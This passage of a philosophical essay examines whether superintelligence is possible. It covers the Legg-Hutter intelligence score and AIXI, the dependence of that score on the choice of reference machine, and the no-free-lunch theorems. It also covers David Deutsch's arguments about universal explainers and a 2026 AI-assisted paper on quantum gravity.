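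Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it striking that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess.

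LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", even if it could learn anything in ideal conditions. They argued that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

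Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn without limits and LeCun about what it can learn with them. Neither denies that machines could surpass us. LeCun and his co-authors propose that AI research aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that we can't. This is close to superintelligence as defined here, except that the system need not have mastered all the tasks at once. And if people are specialists in the skills that kept their ancestors alive, much better performance than theirs is probably possible at everything else.

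Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of their online supplement. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play simpler board games such as checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo broke records at chess and played Atari video games well. People are more general than either, though they can't learn to do everything that is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't say how to count environments and challenges to make their own description precise.

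### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gives each part of this phrase a mathematical form.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right and nothing otherwise. The agent doesn't need to be told the goal in words, because it can learn the goal from the rewards. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

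The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, described only by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events, provided the total reward can never exceed 1.
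- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter leave out environments that no computer can simulate, partly because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one, and partly because most would have little structure to learn. They must weight the remaining environments unequally because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total.

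They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Only 10 is marked correct on intelligence tests, so a preference for simplicity is already part of how intelligence is measured.

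Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. A very complex environment that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is easy.

The score favours breadth. Deep Blue would do extremely well at chess, but the chess environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. They don't know how well a person would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, and Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's score may not be very high compared with those of some machine learning algorithms.

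### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises this score, in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives each the probability weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lower the probability of the others.

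In the coin game, one hypothesis is that the coins are fair, and another is that both always land heads. Suppose the program for "always heads" is five bits longer, so AIXI initially assigns it 1/32 the probability of fair coins. Both coins then land heads on ten tosses in a row. Fair coins would do this about once in a million times, while "always heads" predicts it with certainty. AIXI would now assign "always heads" about 33,000 times the probability of fair coins, and would guess two heads on the next toss.

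To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible future, works out how probable each one is under its current beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It assumes that it will keep choosing this way, which allows it to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need to plan ahead with a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom gets a small reward. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives a much larger one than resting, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

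AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action when the expected future reward from what it might learn exceeds the reward it gives up by taking that action.

No agent has a higher weighted average across environments than AIXI, but in any particular environment some other agent may do better. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds any sensible person says yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. Someone who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, because games with a hidden exception in round 13 are more complex than games without one and so have less weight.

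No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes μ, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. Even with every value of K known, calculating the expected rewards of every possible future would take far too long.

Genewein and colleagues, however, describe algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to get closer to it with more computing power. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in the score, so they are mostly of theoretical interest. Replacing AIXI's assumptions with a "speed prior", a set of assumptions that a computer can work with, gives a computable agent, but this is also impractical.

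A computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum in a version of the score that discounts distant rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with an agent that uses a lookup table. The table stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation in the first k steps, and after that the agent can do anything. If k is large enough, the later rewards barely affect the score.

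This proves that such an agent exists as a mathematical object, but it doesn't show how to build one. If the environment can send ten different signals at each step, there are 10^80 possible histories after 80 steps, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Filling in the table would also require knowing what AIXI would do after each history.

### Dependence on the reference machine

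The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a "reference machine", a universal computer that someone has to choose. A small example shows how the choice can matter. There are three tasks, and a second machine reverses their complexities:

| Task | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine |
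|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 (1/2) | 3 (1/8) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 (1/4) | 2 (1/4) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 (1/8) | 1 (1/2) |

On the first machine, A scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.55 and B scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525, so A is slightly more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.125 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.175 and B still scores 0.525, so B is now three times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

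Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed interpreter program, so changing machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length. Legg and Hutter therefore expected the choice of machine to matter little. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of ten bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Bad starting assumptions do limited harm to an agent that only predicts, because it sees what actually happens and corrects itself after a bounded number of extra mistakes. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable way of behaving, they give a high initial probability to a world where the agent gets no further reward once it departs from that behaviour. AIXI with this prior keeps to the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects at least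 a small reward from doing so, so it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards. If the prescribed behaviour is to predict a sequence of bits and get only one in three right, AIXI will do this indefinitely, though it could do better by guessing at random.

The same method can push AIXI's score close to zero. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score with a suitable choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

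They consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. This doesn't help much, because by Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that keeps AIXI dogmatic whenever AIXI expects a reward above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to simulate the standard machine. The interpreter that the standard machine needs to simulate this one is also fairly short if the prescribed behaviour is simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine is standard.

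Forcing the agent to explore helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and acts for a while as if the chosen one were true. This can let an agent eventually approach optimal behaviour even if it began with bad assumptions. However, Leike and Hutter point out that the exploring agent they examine has to try actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous.

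The choice of machine matters less when one agent does at least as well as the others on every task and better on most. In the example, an agent C that earned 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 would meet this condition and score higher than both A and B on every possible machine. The reply to Kelly made the same argument, but it works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. A definition of superintelligence therefore has to refer to the tasks people care about, as the definitions of Bostrom and of Genewein and colleagues do.

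### No-free-lunch theorems

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average. Similar results hold for prediction. Suppose an agent sees the first three bits of a four-bit sequence and has to predict the last one. If all 16 possible sequences are equally likely, 111 is as likely to be followed by 0 as by 1, and the same is true of every other three-bit beginning, so every prediction rule is right exactly half the time on average.

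LeCun and his co-authors use this to argue that no system could be good at everything computable. They add that an agent with finite energy would have to divide it among infinitely many tasks, so the energy for each would approach zero. A system that concentrates on fewer tasks would do better at them.

If the target is strong performance at every computable task, they are right that nothing could meet it. But the theorems allow one system to be better than another at nearly everything that comes up in a world with regularities. Suppose that half the time the sequence is one of 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010, and the rest of the time it is any of the 16 possible sequences, all equally likely. The rule "continue the pattern" is now right 75% of the time, and the opposite rule 25%. The actual world has many such regularities. The same physical laws hold everywhere, and what someone learns about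 one problem often helps with others.

The theorems also imply that a person does no better than a mouse when performance is averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. People are still more intelligent than mice in the world we live in, so the theorems don't rule out a machine that is more intelligent than people.

The argument about energy assumes that an agent has to divide its effort in advance. But a person spends energy only on the books they read, not on every book that anyone could write. Memory and training time are harder to share, and LeCun and his co-authors cite evidence that training a model on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each of them. They expect that a system trained on both protein folding and household tasks such as folding laundry would not match a specialist at protein folding, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. This limit doesn't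 rule out superintelligence, because a superintelligence can have specialised parts.

They also point out that many planning problems are intractable in the worst case. This limits any machine, but also people. No person or program can compute perfect play in chess, but programs still play far better than any human.

### Where people stand on the measure

Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. Leike and Hutter note that no computable agent can reach the top Legg-Hutter score, whichever reference machine is used. The exception is when all rewards after a fixed number of steps are ignored, because some reference machines then give every agent the same score. If a computer could in principle simulate a person, as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies, then every person is below the top score.

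This doesn't show how far below the maximum people score, and the gap could be tiny on a rigged machine. A more ordinary argument suggests that it isn't tiny on any reasonable machine. A short program can set multiplication problems with twenty-digit numbers and reward right answers, and people mostly fail at these problems when working in their heads. An agent that behaved exactly like a given person, but multiplied correctly once it had seen that right answers were rewarded, would score higher. The same is true of the many other simple tasks that people do badly.

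It is much less clear that a higher score means more of what people care about. Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI, which is why Leike calls AIXI's top score "not surprising" in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Critics also reject the reasons for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says "we cannot sympathize" with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. Simple environments are not always the important ones. Curing a disease matters more to people than winning a coin game, but simulating the human body would take a very long program, so the score gives that environment almost no weight.

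Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in our world. They suggest that the measure could include only tasks of present and future human interest, but applying this limit strictly would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It would also bring back the problem of choosing the tasks, which the average was supposed to solve.

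It may be a mistake to ask whether such a definition is correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a precise replacement for a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory. Carnap wanted the replacement to be exact, simple, useful to science, and reasonably close to the ordinary meaning. The Legg-Hutter score is exact and, given a reference machine, fairly simple. It matches the ordinary meaning of intelligence less well, since it might rank a fairly basic learning algorithm above a person.

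### From the limit down and from today's systems up

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. One is to use AIXI as an upper limit on the intelligence of any system. The other is to extrapolate from today's systems and their trends, though a superintelligence may be very different from these systems.

The upper limit applies to systems of any design. For example, no method of learning can make fewer mistakes, on the same weighted average, than the one AIXI uses, so even a superintelligence would need some minimum amount of data. But the limit doesn't show how close a real machine could come to it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a design for a modern combustion engine. They say the theory has not been the main cause of recent progress in AI.

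They do see a possible connection between language models and AIXI. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text and adjusting it when it assigns a low probability to what actually comes next. A model that predicts well in effect contains a compact description of its data, and AIXI predicts by favouring the most compact descriptions. Training a large enough model on broad enough data could therefore roughly approximate the predicting half of AIXI. Developers could then add planning and search to supply the other half.

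Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that present methods could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. The connection to AIXI also describes the limit of unlimited computing power and data. A method can approach AIXI in that limit and still level off well short of superintelligence with any amount that people could afford. The theory can't settle whether present methods will do so, but measurements of what the trained systems can do might.

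## Whether a theory of intelligence must come first

Measurements of today's AI systems are evidence about superintelligence only if those systems have something relevant in common with a superintelligence. David Deutsch, who argued that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, thinks they don't. He is sure that thinking machines are possible, but he thinks AI research has made no progress toward them, because nobody has a theory of how minds create explanations.

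### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's "Creative blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, argues that AGI must be possible because a computer could simulate a brain. The philosopher John Searle had objected that people always compare the mind with the latest machine, once the steam engine and later the telegraph. Deutsch replied that the computer is not a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

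Yet Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thinks the missing idea is philosophical. He follows Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting theories from observations. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch applies this even to imitation. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and gather kindling has to guess what these actions are for before copying them usefully. Bayes' rule can't supply the guess, because it only adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses that someone already has. AIXI avoids this problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, which no real machine can do.

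In the full version of *Creative blocks*, Deutsch also argues that nobody can specify a program with this ability the way they would specify other programs. A programmer can say in advance what a payroll program should output for each employee. To do the same for a program that discovers new physics, the programmer would already need to know the new physics.

Chess programs are Deutsch's main example of what AI researchers do instead. A chess position has far too many continuations for a computer to search them all, so programmers focus the search on the few likely to lead to a win. He says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further. A person can also decide to play for an interesting position, or give up chess and invent another game. The program plays well because its designers have excluded such ideas. Deutsch therefore considers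 AI the opposite of AGI and holds that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", as Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises one of his talks.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, described what he called the first-step fallacy, an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a program with a little of what minds have is on a continuous path to a program with all of it, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

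Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that no tree is tall enough. Otto Lilienthal's gliders of the 1890s couldn't take off from level ground, but the Wright brothers learned a lot from them. Dreyfus is right that early success doesn't show that an approach will keep working, but to show that it won't, he would need to identify the limit it will reach.

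Deutsch's claim about narrowing fits chess programs much better than language models. Developers train a single model on text about nearly everything, and the same model then translates, writes software and proves theorems. He could answer that training still narrows the model, since it learns to treat almost every possible string of words as very unlikely. But in this sense people narrow too when they learn a language. Language models may still lack something necessary for creating explanations, but the history of chess programs doesn't show that they do.

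### Whether one mind can be superior in kind

Deutsch also denies that any machine could be as far above us as we are above ants. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create any explanation that can be created. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. Technology can raise a person's speed and memory to match those of any other being.
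3. People can create explanations, and nothing except speed and memory limits which ones.
4. Therefore, people could understand anything that a machine or an alien could understand.

Brains are universal computers in the sense that anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out the instructions of any program by hand. But they can do this without understanding what the program is doing. Someone could spend years working through a theorem-proving program and end up with a correct proof that they did not understand.

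In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. On his view, an ape's brain hardware is therefore nearly good enough for human thought, and computational universality can't explain why people understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. The argument depends on the claim that human explanation has no limits of its own.

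The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that human understanding has limits, and that aliens might grasp things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that any special brain part the aliens had would be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so engineers could build a device that computed the same signals and attach it to a person. He says the same about someone born without the part of the brain needed to feel love.

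This shows at most that people could become able to understand what the aliens understand. Engineers could turn an ape into a physicist by a similar method. If we needed a new brain part to follow an alien's thoughts, it would be natural to say that the alien's mind had been superior in kind until we got that part.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can explain where the limit would be. He told Patel that a theory on which something is impossible must explain why, as mathematicians can for undecidable propositions. This is a good reason not to assert that a limit exists, but weak evidence that there isn't one. Our record of understanding strange things includes only our successes, and a truth permanently beyond us would look like any other unsolved problem. Deutsch accepts that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

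### Differences between people

Patel objected that if everyone is a universal explainer, people who score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey should be able to invent quantum computing. By his figures, 21% to 24% of Americans score at that level, which means they can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch said in principle they could. Brain damage can make such things impossible for someone, but he thought it couldn't account for nearly a quarter of the population. The rest, he argued, must differ in "software", meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

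Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as one person's scores on different days. He also cited a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for every cause. He suggested that IQ scores might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond, without realising it, to some feature that identical twins share.

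Patel's argument is stronger. The other explanation requires adoptive parents who have never met to respond to the same unidentified feature in the same way, and strongly enough to make the twins' scores almost as similar as those of one person tested twice. It is much simpler to suppose that genes affect how well people learn and reason. The studies of separated twins are small, and many of the twins grew up in fairly similar homes, but these problems would only reduce the estimate.

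However, the evidence from twins doesn't refute the claim about universal explainers. Deutsch allows for differences in speed and memory, so genes could make one person faster than another, or better at keeping several things in mind. He also allows that genes can affect a person's initial software. The objection does show that the word "only" should give little comfort. If modest differences in speed, memory and starting ideas separate people who can't add up a deposit slip from people who invent quantum algorithms, then minds of the same kind can differ enormously in what they achieve.

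### Whether speed and memory would be enough

Even if Deutsch is right that no machine could have a thought that humans could not, in principle, also have, superintelligence would still be possible under the performance-based definitions, because enough fast emulations of human experts would seem to meet even the demanding definition from Genewein and colleagues.

Deutsch's own premises support the same conclusion. He wrote in 2012 that a single exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and that anyone could copy an AGI program into many computers "at the touch of a button". He worried about how to count the votes if somebody made billions of copies. In 2019 he added that each copy needs its own hardware, which makes copying expensive for the AGI. That expense limits the number of copies, but it doesn't imply a limit close to one.

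More memory could also help a mind find connections that it would miss with more time alone. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 114 years to read five billion words, roughly the length of the English Wikipedia. At 1,000 times that speed, it would take about six weeks. But the person would have forgotten nearly all of it by the end, and so would rarely notice that a result in one article solved a problem in another. A million results can be paired in about 500 billion ways. A mind that kept them all available could find useful pairs that no human reader would, even if a human could easily understand each pair once it was found.

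Deutsch replied that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, as they have since they invented writing. Patel doubted that engineers could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Neurons can't fire 1,000 times faster than they do, so a person who wanted to keep up would probably have to become an emulation. Even if everyone did so, that would affect only whether people fell behind. A human who could think 1,000 times faster and forget nothing would greatly exceed the best human performance so far and be a good candidate for a superintelligence.

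Deutsch's argument is therefore a serious objection to the idea that a quality superintelligence would be permanently beyond human comprehension, but it gives no reason to doubt that machines could greatly outperform us.

### Building a mind without a theory

People might need a theory of intelligence to build a mind, to recognise one, or to know how far minds can go. These needs are separate, as the history of the steam engine shows, but Deutsch tends to treat them as one. Engineers built and compared steam engines for over a century before anyone knew how good an engine could be. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and mine owners could compare engines by measuring how much water each lifted per bushel of coal. Sadi Carnot didn't work out the maximum efficiency of such engines until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

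Yudkowsky and Soares take this kind of view of AI, and say that their claims about superintelligence don't rest on a theory of intelligence. Evolution produced people without one. Deutsch can hardly deny this. In 2019 he considered evolving AGIs from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected that a success would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he didn't say that it couldn't succeed.

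He does think that researchers must give up the usual technique of choosing a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He expects a program that serves a fixed objective to lack creativity, because a mind has to be free to form and revise its own objectives. But the criterion that shapes a mind need not be the mind's own aim. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and study prime numbers. Similarly, a developer who trains a network to predict text chooses the criterion by which training changes the network, but doesn't decide everything the resulting system will do.

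AI researchers have had more success with general methods of search and learning than with putting their theories of thought into programs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power repeatedly outperformed programs with human knowledge of the task built in.

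The blogger Scott Alexander's post "We're not Platonists, we've just learned the bitter lesson" draws on Sutton to answer critics who think that predictions of superintelligence treat intelligence as a single, almost mystical substance. He replies that intelligence only has to exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that most concepts do. Physical strength is also fuzzy, since it covers many muscles and many kinds of lifting, but coaches can increase it without first settling what it is. He adds that treating intelligence as something general has been the most fruitful approach to AI so far.

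This is a strong reply to the claim that builders must have a theory first, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence from present methods. Newcomen's successors could improve their engines by trial and error because they could measure how each change affected the amount of coal burned. Trial and error on steam engines would never have given them a nuclear reactor, because people discovered fission through physics. The bitter lesson generalises from tasks on which learning and search eventually worked, and superintelligence may or may not be such a task.

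Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies brains and AI safety, argues in "Foom & Doom", a 2025 series of posts, that language models won't lead to superintelligence. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has yet worked out, and that once researchers understand it, superintelligence could follow quickly and on modest hardware. He agrees with Deutsch that AI lacks a central idea, but they differ greatly on what would happen if somebody found it.

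Deutsch also suspects that the missing idea is small. He argues that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences in their DNA. In 2012 he found it plausible that a single idea stood between us and AGI, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, most of which probably have no effect on the brain. But the inference is shaky, because these differences are instructions for turning an ape's brain into a human one, and a short update to a large program can have dramatic effects without containing most of what makes the program work.

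If Byrnes and Deutsch are right, some theory is necessary in practice, because searching without one would take too long. But evolution produced intelligence without a theory, so one isn't necessary in principle. And a missing theory is no reason to think superintelligence is impossible to build, since people can discover theories.

### Recognising a mind without a theory

Deutsch has several objections to tests of general intelligence. Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine or person and tries to tell which it is, requires a judge who can already think. Deutsch also sees no reason to expect that a program that fools the judge for longer is closer to being a person. And a general intelligence can refuse to cooperate. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it, which pupils who have learned to disobey might not take.

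His account of prehistory gives another reason for caution. For hundreds of thousands of years, he says, people with our mental potential invented almost nothing in a typical generation, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. The details are speculative, but if he is right, an observer who looked for innovation would have wrongly concluded that these people couldn't innovate.

Impressive behaviour can mislead in the other direction. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar places, so another cat would do the same in the same circumstances. Training data can play a similar role in AI systems. This is a good reason to distrust their success on problems whose answers they may have stored, but a much weaker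 reason to dismiss their success on previously unsolved problems, which now include famous open problems in mathematics.

Patel also asked about a program that learned to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch said that the valuable idea would be the designer's, and that no AI short of an AGI could originate an idea like the smartphone. The reasoning in the first answer is too broad, because we could also use it to credit Einstein's discoveries to his teachers. The second answer is more useful because it describes something to look for. If a program came up with such an idea, Deutsch would have to accept that it was an AGI or give up his theory.

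In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked David Deutsch to imagine a future model called GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The explanation matters to him because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output.

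This concession is important because Altman's model would convince Deutsch by what it had done, whether or not anyone had a theory of how it created explanations. It is consistent with his 2019 remark that we will know an AGI when we see one, though he added that this won't help anyone build it. He seems to think that ordinary test scores are no evidence of general intelligence, but that a sufficiently creative achievement with the right history would be.

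The test can't rely on a language model's account alone of why it chose a problem. The model was trained on thousands of such accounts by scientists and could write a convincing one even if it was false. Researchers would need records of what the system had considered and abandoned, and ideally would check whether it chose differently when its stated reasons no longer applied. Failing the test also wouldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since physicists have it and none has yet solved quantum gravity.

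### The quantum gravity paper of November 2026

Quantum gravity is the unsolved problem of combining quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In late November 2026, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a way to do this in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He wrote that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in a "back and forth collaboration" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The collaboration lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

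Chandrasekaran considers regions of spacetime bounded by light cones, the surfaces that light traces out as it spreads from a point or converges on one. He solves the equations of general relativity on these boundaries and turns the remaining free quantities into quantum ones. From this he argues that a region of limited size has finitely many independent quantum states. He also derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies.

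Physicists who have examined the paper don't think it solves the problem. Christopher Mogni disputes the argument for finitely many states in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026). Chandrasekaran limits the size of a region by limiting the reading of a "clock", which roughly measures how far light travels from near the region's starting point to its edge. Mogni shows that, in a simplified version of the theory, the smallest possible reading rises past any limit as the description of gravitational waves becomes finer, which would leave no states. Whether the full theory avoids this is still open. Mogni also argues that even if some states remain, the proof that their number is finite has a gap.

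In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) writes that Chandrasekaran's paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He objects that it assumes a central symmetry of general relativity instead of deriving it, and that its argument for recovering general relativity relies on a quantity Chandrasekaran never constructs. Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents compare the paper with 21 known obstacles to this approach. They judged that it solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He hasn't checked all of their work, so the count is less reliable than his own objections.

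Some reactions are more favorable. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), 2026) reports that the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri sees some progress in the paper, though not a solution, and doubts that a similar paper would have attracted so much attention before the rise of AI. Chandrasekaran himself lists several open questions. He hasn't yet calculated how two gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, scatter off each other, which he calls an important test of the theory.

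The paper doesn't meet the terms Deutsch accepted. It hasn't solved quantum gravity, and Chandrasekaran credits the model with calculations and proofs, not with choosing the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a similar division of work across that month's AI results in mathematics and physics, with human researchers still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

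The paper also shows that the test would be hard to apply. Oppenheim points out that a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but physics has nothing comparable. If a program produced the correct theory of quantum gravity, physicists might still argue about it for decades.

### Knowing how far minds can go

Theory matters most for finding the limits of intelligence, as the history of the steam engine suggests. Early engines turned roughly half a percent of the heat from their coal into useful work, and by the 1830s the best ones managed a little over 10%. An engineer who extrapolated another twentyfold improvement would have predicted an engine that did twice as much work as the energy in its coal allowed.

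Carnot's theory gives the actual limit on the fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. The limit is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the boiler and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. The formula also shows that making the boiler hotter raises the limit. Engineers couldn't have learned either fact just by plotting the performance of past engines.

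Nobody has a formula like this for minds. AIXI's score doesn't show what a machine of a given size could achieve. If Deutsch's theory of universal explainers is right, only speed and memory limit what a mind can understand, but the theory is untested, and it doesn't predict how well a mind with a given speed or memory would perform. Trends in machine performance can't replace such a formula on their own, because a trend can look the same whether performance is close to its limit or very far from it.

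For superintelligence to be possible, the limit on intelligence only has to be well above the best humans, and nobody needs to know where that limit is. An example can show this for a particular task without any theory, as calculators do for multiplication.

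## Arguments that machines cannot do it

Some critics argue that machines can't reach even human-level intelligence. If they are right, no machine will be superintelligent, even if intelligence greater than ours is possible in principle. The best-known mathematical arguments of this kind appeal to the behaviour of complex systems, the difficulty of learning from data, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

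### Complex systems that nobody can model

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe argued in a 2022 book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They restate the argument and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
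2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Therefore, no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system never settles into equilibrium, evolves over time, and behaves differently in different contexts. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because a few equations capture its behaviour despite its many parts. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model parts of a complex system, and they count language models as partial models that mostly get syntax right, but they deny that anyone can model the whole system.

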